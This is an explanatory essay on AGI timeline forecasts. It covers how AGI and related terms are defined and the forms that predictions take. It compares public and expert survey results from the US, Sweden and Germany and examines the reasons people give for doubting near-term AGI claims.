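# Public skepticism about AGI timelines and the effect of missed predictions on trust in experts

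## What does it mean to say that AGI is near, and to doubt it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people can. Today's systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write software and solve hard mathematical problems, but they still make elementary mistakes and lose track of long conversations. The companies behind them are openly working toward AGI, and several of their leaders say it is a few years away. Many people do not believe them. Researchers have made confident predictions about thinking machines since the 1950s, many of which failed, and the people making such predictions now often benefit from being believed. Yet some forecasters also think AGI is very close, including some who have no product to sell.

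In the AI field, a timeline is an estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. Judging a timeline, or the people who reject it, requires knowing exactly what the forecaster expects to arrive and what sort of claim they are making about the date.

### AGI and its neighbors

There is no generally accepted test for AGI, so forecasters write their own definitions. One of the most exact is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.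 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, instead forecasts "powerful AI", meaning systems whose intellectual abilities match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution, regardless of how it works. Either AGI or transformative AI could arrive without the other. A machine could match people at nearly all intellectual work and change little for years if firms were slow to adopt it, and a less general machine could upend whole industries. The Forecasting Research Institute measures something close to transformative AI with the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards sit at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In spring 2026 the experts gave, on average,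 a 70% chance that AI would be at level 8 or higher by 2040, yet they put AGI, on the strict definition above, around 2050. So a person can consistently expect AI to have an effect as large as electricity's soon and AGI to arrive a good deal later.

Survey researchers also use the term high-level machine intelligence for machines that outperform people at all or nearly all tasks, and their results show that forecasts can depend heavily on the definition. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. A group of 774 estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a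 50% chance by 2116.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do all tasks ought to be close to doing all jobs. Yet asking about jobs instead of tasks produced a date 69 years later, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. The questions also differed in smaller ways. Only the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the one about jobs came after questions about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, although the instructions were to ignore the advantages of being human. The review's other guess, that respondents did not think very carefully, is harder to dismiss. A newspaper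 could have used the same survey to report either that researchers expected machines to overtake people in 24 years or that they expected it to take 93 years.

Even writers who agree on what AGI is may be predicting the dates of different events. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several: the development of a system with certain abilities, its first effects in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

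### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest way to say that AGI is near is to name a year. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with the words "AGI 2027". The prediction is wrong if 2027 ends without AGI, and strictly speaking it would also have been wrong if AGI had arrived well before 2027. But Benaich didn't define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on how to score the prediction. At the end of 2027, Benaich and a critic could therefore look at the same machines and disagree about whether he was right.

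A prediction that AGI will arrive "by early 2027" fails only if the deadline passes without it. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by a skeptic at an AI safety nonprofit in autumn 2025, made this prediction specific enough to check. It interpreted powerful AI as AI that could carry out AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of most companies and laboratories, and automate the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI systems obviously cannot do these things at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Outsiders might not be able to tell right away, because a company can keep its best systems in-house for a while.

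More careful forecasters give a probability that AGI will arrive by a certain date, so they are not simply wrong if the date passes without it. If someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030 and it has not arrived by then, the outcome they thought more likely has happened. Their forecasts can still be poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities do not match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about one in five of the events given a 20% chance should occur. AGI can arrive only once, so whether it arrives cannot by itself show how well calibrated a forecaster is.

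A single event is evidence against a forecaster who considered it very unlikely. This happened in November 2026 to the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes mathematical models of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution amounted to a speedup of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given under a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They took this as a sign that the model was wrong and looked for the error. The forecast had been too cautious, and people who complain of hype tend not to count misses of that kind.

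A median forecast is the date by which a person thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. It is easy to mistake for a prediction that AGI will arrive on that date. In an August 2025 copy of the forecasting site Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was July 2032, but the forecasters also gave a quarter of the probability to dates before late November 2027 and another quarter to dates after December 2041. Someone who remembers only "2032" misses the fourteen-year range between those dates. If July 2032 passes without AGI, that will be an outcome the forecasters considered as likely as not.

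Median forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents to name the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and the 50% date was 17 years away. It was 34 years away for the other half, who instead gave the probability of arrival by fixed years.

The median is also different from the mode, the single most likely year. Readers confused the two with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only his mode. Newspapers later compared that old mode with his new median and reported the difference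 as a change of mind. The AI Futures Project called this comparison wrong in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

Finally, a forecast may come with a condition. The AI Futures Project has said since August 2026 that its dates hold only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development, 2027 can pass without testing the forecast. People who heard only the year will probably still consider the prediction missed.

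Companies often don't say how likely they think their AGI forecasts are, so the audience has to guess. Redwood Research observes that some of Anthropic's wording ("we expect") suggests a probability above 50%, while other wording ("could") suggests perhaps 25%.

### How far apart forecasters stand

As of November 2026, predicted dates for AGI range from a few months away to the middle of the century. Anthropic's official date is the earliest, though as far as Redwood Research could tell, the company last confirmed something like it in September 2025. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and leads Google's AI work, now expects AGI in two to three years, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* translates as 2028 or 2029. At the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues all think that AI able to replace the human researchers at an AI company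 will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, while the superforecasters have a median of 2047. Both groups' dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median member of each group puts the chance of that at 80%.

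That last condition makes the panel more skeptical than its headline figure suggests. Multiplying the two figures gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and even odds some time in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because group medians do not combine exactly. The panelists were also forecasting when most of them will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is first built. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition too strict because it requires skill with robots, where progress lags, and too lax because it requires neither long independent work nor new scientific ideas.

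Different definitions don't explain the whole gap between forecasts. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is, if anything, a higher bar than the panel's 90th percentile, yet the group expects AI to reach it about two decades sooner. Some of the gap may come from timing, since the panel answered in April and May and the AI Futures Project revised its dates in November, days after METR's report. Most of it seems to be real disagreement about how fast AI will improve once AI does much of the research.

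### Four kinds of doubt

Someone who dismisses the claim that AGI is two years away may be rejecting the date, the speaker, the possibility of AGI, or the call to do something about it. People often hold one of these doubts without the others.

The skeptic at Redwood Research clearly doubts only the date. In autumn 2025, this skeptic gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance, but thought AI of that level more likely than not within ten years and society badly unprepared for it. More recently, Naam also questions the speed of progress, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the well-known forecasts rest on tidy benchmark tasks and that real work is messier. According to Naam, the length of task that AI completes at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's measurements implied. He explicitly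 calls the forecasters honest and intelligent. For skeptics like him, a missed date confirms their view about speed but is little evidence about anyone's character.

People who doubt the speaker start with the speaker's motives. Leaders of AI companies want to raise money, and people who expected little from AI seldom end up running such a company. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He may still sincerely believe the date he gives, but a listener can fairly wonder how much of the urgency reflects his forecast and how much is meant to prompt action.

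The same suspicion can extend to people outside the companies. METR's estimate, which changed many people's timelines, came from four researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders have to take it on trust. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. But a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, and company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He judged that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic and that nearly everyone else had expected slower progress than occurred.

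Doubt about whether AGI is possible differs from both, because moving the forecast to a later date would not resolve it. Some people think that no machine could ever do what a human mind does. Others hold the milder view that present methods will never produce AGI, though other methods might. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 20% chance that the panel will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists. That 20% also has to cover slow progress, catastrophe and disputes over the definition, so the belief that AGI is impossible cannot be very strong among these experts. A person who thinks AGI is impossible may see every missed date as confirmation, but the confirmation is weak, because a forecast that was only two years too early would also miss.

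Doubt about action concerns what to do if the forecasters might be right. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to an airplane that 30% of experts expect to explode, where the lack of consensus is no reason to board. By this reasoning, people can reject the predicted date and still want preparations, as some do. The Redwood skeptic called even a 6% chance very concerning. Zvi thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, and he rejects both plans that need time beyond 2027 and plans that collapse if it arrives later.

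A person can also accept an early date and reject the alarm. Of the researchers who answered Grace and colleagues, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. The airplane comparison is weak here too, because a passenger loses little by skipping a flight, whereas pausing AI development would mean giving up a great deal if the danger turned out to be distant or small. A skeptic can therefore accept the odds and still oppose a pause.

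## Does the public think AGI is near?

Surveys conflict on whether the public expects AGI soon. In 2018 and 2023, American adults gave earlier dates for human-level AI than most experts did. In 2024, most people in a Swedish sample said machines would never be able to do every job. In 2026, members of the American public expected AI to handle day-long programming tasks reliably in 2037, seven years later than experts did. Opinion may have shifted, and Swedes may differ from Americans, but much of the conflict probably comes from what researchers asked and who answered.

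### Early dates

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *High-level machine intelligence*, asked 2,000 Americans in 2018 how likely high-level machine intelligence was to exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person at each task, and told respondents to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for people, such as serving on a jury. The median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

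To compare these answers with experts' forecasts, Zhang and Dafoe fitted a curve to each person's three probabilities and averaged the curves. The public's average curve reached 50% in 2026. The same method gave 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016. Zhang and Dafoe also cite a study by Toby Walsh that found a smaller gap. The median expert in that study gave a 50% chance by 2061, and the median reader of a news article about AI gave a 50% chance by 2039.

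Definitions could explain some of this gap, because the researchers in 2016 had to imagine machines better than all people at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that definitions explain much of it, because the gap is so large and because a pilot survey in July 2017 also produced early dates, with a median probability of 44% by 2027 and 62% by 2037. I don't think either argument settles the matter.

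The pilot asked about AI with the intelligence of an average person, which is an easier standard than the one given to researchers, although Zhang and Dafoe present the two as equivalent. When Grace and colleagues later asked researchers about occupations instead of tasks, the forecast date moved by 69 years, so wording could explain a 35-year gap.

Technical education made only a modest difference. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave median probabilities of 50% by 2028 and 73% by 2068, lower than the rest of the sample but still much higher than the AI researchers.

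Americans gave even earlier dates in the Sentience Institute's nationally representative AIMS survey in 2023. The median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. At the end of that year, Metaculus forecasters predicted AGI in August 2032.

The two-year date passed in 2025, but it is hard to say whether the prediction failed. The institute deliberately left all three terms undefined to record what people took them to mean. Respondents expected general AI three years before human-level AI, so they probably understood "AGI" as something weaker than researchers do. Someone who took it to mean a chatbot that can discuss any subject could say that AGI arrived on time, or that it already existed at the time of the survey. Lee raised the same problem with Benaich's "AGI 2027".

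### Later dates, and never

The most skeptical answers come from Sweden, where 71.6% of the 938 people who gave a usable answer said AI would never produce computers or robots able to do "all types of jobs" as well as people. *When Will AI Transform Society* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports the survey, which invited a random sample of 4,046 adults and received 1,026 completed questionnaires between June and October 2024. Respondents who said it would happen then chose a period, from less than one year to more than 20.

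According to the paper's abstract, respondents projected AGI "beyond 20 years", but the paper's own figures don't support this. Of all respondents, 13.1% expected such machines within ten years and 15.2% expected them later, including only 5.4% who chose more than 20 years. Nearly half of the minority who expected them at all therefore expected them within a decade. Respondents who rated their own knowledge of AI highly gave about the same dates as those who did not.

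These respondents did not dismiss AI in general. About 83% expected it to bring very significant medical advances, most of them within ten years. More respondents expected superintelligent machines that people could not control (34%) than expected machines to do every job (28%). At least some must therefore have thought a machine could escape human control and still be unable to do certain jobs. That makes sense if they took "all types of jobs" literally and thought of nurses, priests or plumbers.

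Americans gave nearly the opposite answer a year later. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette poll published by the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. It described "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running research projects, diagnosing patients and managing corporate strategy. Very few respondents said that such AI would never exist. 75% expected companies to build it, 15% expected something to prevent it and 10% were unsure. For "superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, 67% expected it and 23% expected something to prevent it.

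Respondents agreed much less about when either kind of AI would arrive, though they expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the pollsters told respondents beforehand that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, which may have made expert-level AI seem more likely. But when introducing superhuman AI, the pollsters also told respondents that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within weeks or months. Few respondents accepted that, so they were not simply repeating what they had read.

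Between March 31 and April 2, 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adult citizens how AI compares with professionals at tasks such as translating, performing surgery and judging court cases, and how it will compare "a decade from now". Each person rated a random 15 of the 22 tasks.

Respondents gave similar answers for the two dates. Averaged over the tasks, about 37% said AI already does at least as well as professionals, and about 41% said it will in ten years. The share rose from 54% to 55% for software and from 30% to 42% for driving, the largest increase. A majority expected AI to match professionals in 2036 at only five of the tasks: translation, software, weather prediction, stock-market prediction and personalized recommendations.

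Some Americans may expect AI to make no progress for a decade, but the similar ratings may also reflect fatigue or lack of interest, since respondents rated long lists of tasks twice on the same five-point scale. In the same survey, 61% said that AI would affect society a lot, and 64% said that it would reduce the number of American jobs. These answers need not conflict with the ratings, because AI could transform society without being AGI.

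The Forecasting Research Institute has the most direct comparison between the public and experts. From April 20 to May 11, 2026, it asked people when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median member of the public said 2037, the median expert 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The public also expected AI to affect society less overall by 2040, with an average rating of 7.25 on the Technological Richter Scale, closer to credit cards than to electricity. Experts averaged 8.06 and superforecasters 7.89.

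The public's short-term forecast was much closer to the experts'. When the survey began, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took people about an hour and a half. All three groups expected that figure to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026, and the public's median was three. The public's forecast implies a doubling in about eight months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, but the public's median forecast for eight hours was a decade later. On May 8, METR measured a new Anthropic model, Mythos, at three hours and six minutes, already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

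Experts also expected progress to slow after 2026, but by much less than the public did. Many people in the public sample may have answered the two questions separately, using a recent figure as a guide for 2026 and a general sense of "a long way off" for the harder task. This seems more likely than that they expected AI to run into an obstacle soon. If they did answer separately, the 2037 date is weak evidence that they had a considered view about the speed of progress.

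A German study also found that experts, on average, thought future AI scenarios were more likely than the public did. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Philipp Brauner and colleagues surveyed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands. Each participant rated how likely a random selection from 71 scenarios were to happen within ten years. The public thought the frightening scenarios were more likely than the experts did. These included AI that replaces human relationships or escapes human control, which the experts considered very unlikely.

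The public can be slower than experts to expect AI to do things well and quicker to expect it to go wrong. The data come from early 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old and news coverage was intense, and participants judged each scenario only briefly. Still, the pattern could help explain why Americans gave early dates for superintelligence that year, since people asked about a powerful machine may think about the danger rather than the engineering.

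### Why the answers conflict

Surveys seem to get earlier dates when they ask about AI's abilities in broad terms than when they list specific skills. In 2018, the median American gave a 54% chance that machines would surpass the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks within ten years. In 2026, after eight years of rapid progress, most Americans did not expect AI to match professionals at surgery, customer service or running a business within the next ten years. Professionals are a harder standard than the median person, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. However, respondents can answer a question about "almost all tasks" from a general impression of AI, while a question about surgery requires them to imagine a machine operating on a patient.

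Specific wording can also make people more skeptical. The Swedish question required machines to do all types of jobs, so respondents could answer no if they thought even one job was safe from automation. Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have pushed respondents toward "never", and note that it resembles the question about occupations that gave Grace and colleagues a date of 2116. The American poll required expert-level AI to perform well only across "a wide range" of tasks, and most respondents expected it.

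The form of the answer matters too. Swedes had to say whether AI would lead to machines that do every job, so a person who thought the chance was 40% would presumably have said no and been counted under "never". Zhang and Dafoe asked for probabilities, so the same person would have answered 40%. A population in which 72% answer "never" could therefore still give AGI a substantial chance on average.

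Many people do not know. For each task in the YouGov survey, between 16% and 23% of respondents said they were not sure how AI would compare with professionals in a decade. The Swedish question had no "not sure" option, and 88 of the 1,026 participants gave no usable answer. Zhang and Dafoe report forecasts for all 2,000 of their respondents, although 18% of the same sample chose "I don't know" when asked whether high-level machine intelligence would be good or bad for humanity. People with no opinion about a date may answer with a number near 50%, and a median of 54% within ten years is consistent with many of them doing so.

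That can't fully explain the early American dates. Zhang and Dafoe asked for probabilities by fixed years, the format that led AI researchers to give later dates in 2023. The median respondent also raised the probability to 70% within 20 years and 88% within 50, rather than repeating one noncommittal answer.

Surveys also differ in whom they sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's public sample consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the American population. Weighting can correct for having too many graduates or too few young people, but it cannot correct for the respondents' greater interest in forecasting surveys.

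It is unclear which way this biases the result. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 86% of those who scored well on a test of what AI can already do expected expert-level AI, compared with 59% of those who scored badly. If engaged people know more about AI, a less engaged public might be even further from the experts' views. But people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were less likely to expect expert-level AI than those who claimed a working knowledge (71% compared with 78%).

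### A disputed question about 2030

The closest agreement between the public and experts comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked several groups to divide 100% between three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI does half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes.
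- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

On average, the public put the chance of slow progress at 40.8%, moderate progress at 41.0%, and rapid progress, meaning something close to AGI by 2030, at 18.1%. Economists gave 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6%, so the public was the least skeptical of the three groups on this question. Members of the public disagreed a good deal, though, and the middle half of their answers for rapid progress ranged from 5% to 25%.

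These respondents were not typical members of the public. The researchers invited 1,395 people from an online research platform, and 401 completed a survey that took eight hours on average and included background information and historical data. Participants received $30 or $40, plus a chance at a prize for well-argued answers. Karger and colleagues caution that the result describes the people they recruited rather than the population. The survey may show what people expect after a day's reading about AI, which differs from what they would tell a pollster on the phone.

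The three scenarios have also been controversial. The Forecasting Research Institute, several of whose researchers worked on the Chicago paper, had used a similar question in its own panel in 2025. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute presented this in its report as the probability that rapid progress would occur.

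The blogger titotal pointed out that a share of panelists and a probability are different quantities. Suppose, to adapt titotal's example, that a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. A respondent who understood the question would answer 36, and one who mistook it for a question about probability would answer 23. If the institute scored forecasts by absolute instead of squared error, the best answer would be 20, the share in the more likely case.

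The report's own writers had confused the two quantities, so titotal thought many respondents probably had too, and definitely did not expect the general public to get it right. At least one superforecaster admitted the mistake. The institute corrected its report but defended asking about the panel, arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress" without an agreed judge. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that one flawed question out of 18 did not discredit the rest.

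The Chicago survey seems to avoid the worst of this problem because, according to Karger and colleagues, participants gave probabilities that had to add up to one. But participants had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match, so someone who distrusted the experts' judgment could give an answer that differed from what they themselves expected to happen.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, has another objection that applies to both surveys. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard argues that even the slow scenario is very optimistic, particularly about household robots. Respondents could not choose less progress than that, and a scale that starts so high may bias all the answers upward.

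The institute's 2026 survey lends this objection some support. Its public sample did not expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success until 2037. In the Chicago survey, even the "slow" scenario had AI doing half of the software jobs that take a person a day by 2030, and the public gave a 59% chance to scenarios that went well beyond that. The surveys used different samples and success rates, but their answers are still hard to reconcile. Someone who expected AI to be unable to do day-long tasks until the late 2030s could only choose "slow" in the Chicago survey, which would have made them look more optimistic about AI progress than they were.

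### Which doubts the surveys measure

Most of these surveys can detect doubt about the date, but fewer can separate it from doubt that AGI is possible. Someone who thinks AI will not match surgeons by 2036 may expect it to do so in 2040 or never. Only the Swedish and Bryson Gillette surveys let respondents explicitly answer "never". None of the timeline questions measured doubt about the people making forecasts, since respondents gave their own expectations and did not evaluate a forecast by Anthropic or OpenAI. Polls about trust do address that doubt. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

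| Survey | When researchers asked | What respondents judged | Doubt it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | 2018 | Chance of high-level machine intelligence by three dates | Date, mixed with possibility |
| AIMS | 2023 | Years until AGI, without a definition | Date |
| The German study that Petrova describes | Early 2023 | Likelihood of 71 scenarios within ten years | Date, mixed with possibility |
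| Fors Connolly and colleagues | 2024 | Whether machines will do all jobs, and when | Possibility, then date |
| Bryson Gillette | Autumn 2025 | When expert-level and superhuman AI will exist, and how to govern them | Possibility, date and action |
| Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | Which of three scenarios fits 2030 | Date |
| YouGov | Spring 2026 | AI against professionals in ten years | Date, mixed with possibility |
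| Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | When AI will do eight-hour software tasks | Date, for one ability |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | Speaker |

The claim that the public is skeptical about AGI is therefore only partly right. Many people doubt that AI will soon match professionals at particular jobs, and most of the Swedish respondents doubted that it would ever match people at every job. But when researchers asked Americans about powerful AI in general terms, most expected it to arrive, and in 2018 and 2023 they expected it earlier than experts did. Distrust of AI leaders is widespread, but it doesn't show that people think AGI is far away. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, which would be surprising if the public regarded advanced AI as hype.

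## Why do people doubt the claims, and whom do they trust?

No published survey seems to have asked a large sample of people why they doubt that AGI is near. The closest study, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, asked Americans whether they agreed with a statement on a related topic, the risk of extinction from AI, and had them explain their answers in their own words. The one-sentence statement, released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, said that reducing this risk should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it.

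### The reasons people give

Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It set aside everyone who agreed, took no side or had no opinion, which left 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted their explanations into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting. An explanation could count toward several themes.

| Theme | Typical objection | Share of the 342 |
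|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| Not extinction | AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| Not yet | AI is not a threat at present | 21.6% |
| Control | People will always control AI | 8.8% |
| Benefits | AI does more good than harm, or could help people survive | 8.8% |
| Not capable | AI is not intelligent, sentient or independent enough | 5.0% |
| Science fiction | The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
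| Not physical | AI has no body | 0.6% |

The most common objection was that other problems are more important. The wording of the statement probably prompted some of these responses, because it invited people to rank AI against pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who puts AI below nuclear war may still want governments to act on it. Of the younger half of the respondents, 43% raised this objection, many of them naming climate change, compared with 28% of the older half. Half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger, and Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample to match the population, so the objection may be less common among Americans in general.

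"Not yet" is the theme closest to doubt about a timeline. About 74 people, or 7% of everyone who took the survey, gave that reason. Many of them seemed to think that if AI cannot cause extinction now, nobody needs to worry about it now. They may have assumed that progress would be slow or that people would have time to react, but few said so explicitly.

None of the themes concerns failed predictions or the motives of the people who signed. But the statement gives no date and mentions no company, so respondents had little reason to complain about missed dates or profits, even if these matter to them. No other survey seems to have asked people directly whether earlier missed predictions made them doubt new ones, so it is unknown how much those misses contribute to public skepticism.

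Rethink Priorities also warns that the reasons people give may be rationalizations. People often don't know why they believe something and come up with a sensible explanation when a researcher asks, so answering their objection might not change their minds. One reader of the study suggested that people actually judge the warnings by who is worried, and ignore them because they come mostly from male technologists. Rethink Priorities replied that this fit poorly with its own surveys, in which women expected more harm from AI than men did and were more supportive of a pause.

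### How good the reasons are

Critics of the forecasts give fuller reasons than survey respondents do, and readers can judge those reasons on their merits.

People doubt the claims partly because the speakers profit from them. That is a reason to give the claims little weight, but not evidence that they are false. The companies' behavior adds to the suspicion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when a company says its future AI could be vastly more powerful, people naturally ask why the company is racing to build it.

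Another reason is that experts disagree. Someone who hears Hassabis say 2028 or 2029 and a panel of experts say 2050 has no easy way to choose between them, and may decide to ignore both. Research on climate change suggests how people treat claims about expert opinion. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* describes an experiment in which people who received no information guessed that 72% of scientists thought global warming was already under way. A survey of scientists had put the figure at 95%. The researchers showed the survey's results to another group, and 65% of that group did not think the results accurately represented all knowledgeable scientists. About a fifth of these doubters thought the scientists had misstated their views, while 85% objected that the scientists in the survey, who had published in top American journals, were not typical.

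People can therefore reject a report of what experts think without accusing anyone of lying. This objection is stronger for AI than for climate change, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take jobs building it, so a survey of people who build AI will include many of them. AI forecasters also disagree about timelines far more than climate scientists disagree about whether the planet is warming. Still, disagreement over whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2050 is a reason to be unsure of the date, and it doesn't support certainty that AGI is a century away, which most of these experts consider unlikely.

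Many people also judge the forecasts by the AI they use themselves. Axios contrasts a manager who mostly uses AI as a search engine and to improve emails, and doesn't understand the hype, with an Anthropic employee who watches new models improve all day and doesn't consider it hype. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* gives a similar example from spring 2026. While OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about the power of their cybersecurity tools, OpenAI sent a promotional email suggesting that people use ChatGPT to write a kind message asking to reschedule a meeting.

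Disappointment cannot fully explain the public's doubts, though. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 76% of the 1,397 adults in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll said they could trust AI hardly ever or only some of the time. But the same poll found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. These views are compatible, since an unreliable tool can still be much better than people expected. Some of the disappointment may also be about who benefits. Futurism cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which about 64% thought the general population was unlikely ever to gain economically from AI. In that poll, 70% said that AI was moving too fast, so they do not seem to be complaining about a lack of progress.

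The errors today's AI models make are weak evidence about an AGI date several years away, especially if the next models are much better. Axios points out that AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and see early training data on later ones months ahead. But a company that cites its unreleased models as evidence is asking people who have little trust in it to take its word.

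Some critics compare predictions of AGI to prophecies about the end of the world. A skeptic who expects no AGI by 2030 wrote in April 2025 that talk of AGI sounded "millennialist", like a sect's belief that this world will soon end and a better one begin. The skeptic described believers as a closed subculture that tolerates little disagreement and whose members excite one another with ever shorter timelines. A forecast can attract zealous believers and still be correct, but the resemblance is a fair reason to ask whether forecasters welcome criticism and say in advance what would prove them wrong. Some do, such as the AI Futures Project, which publicly looked for the error in its own model. The comparison also seems to matter more to commentators than to the public. Only about ten of the 342 people in the Rethink Priorities study brought up science fiction, and religious prophecy was not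 among the study's themes.

One of the same skeptic's fourteen reasons was that some well-known people who now predict AGI soon had made similar predictions before and been wrong. This may be the most natural reason to doubt a new date, but using it requires knowing the record, as people who follow AI closely do. Someone who first heard of AGI after ChatGPT came out may not remember any missed dates, and may have only a general feeling that technology companies promise too much.

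### Whom people trust

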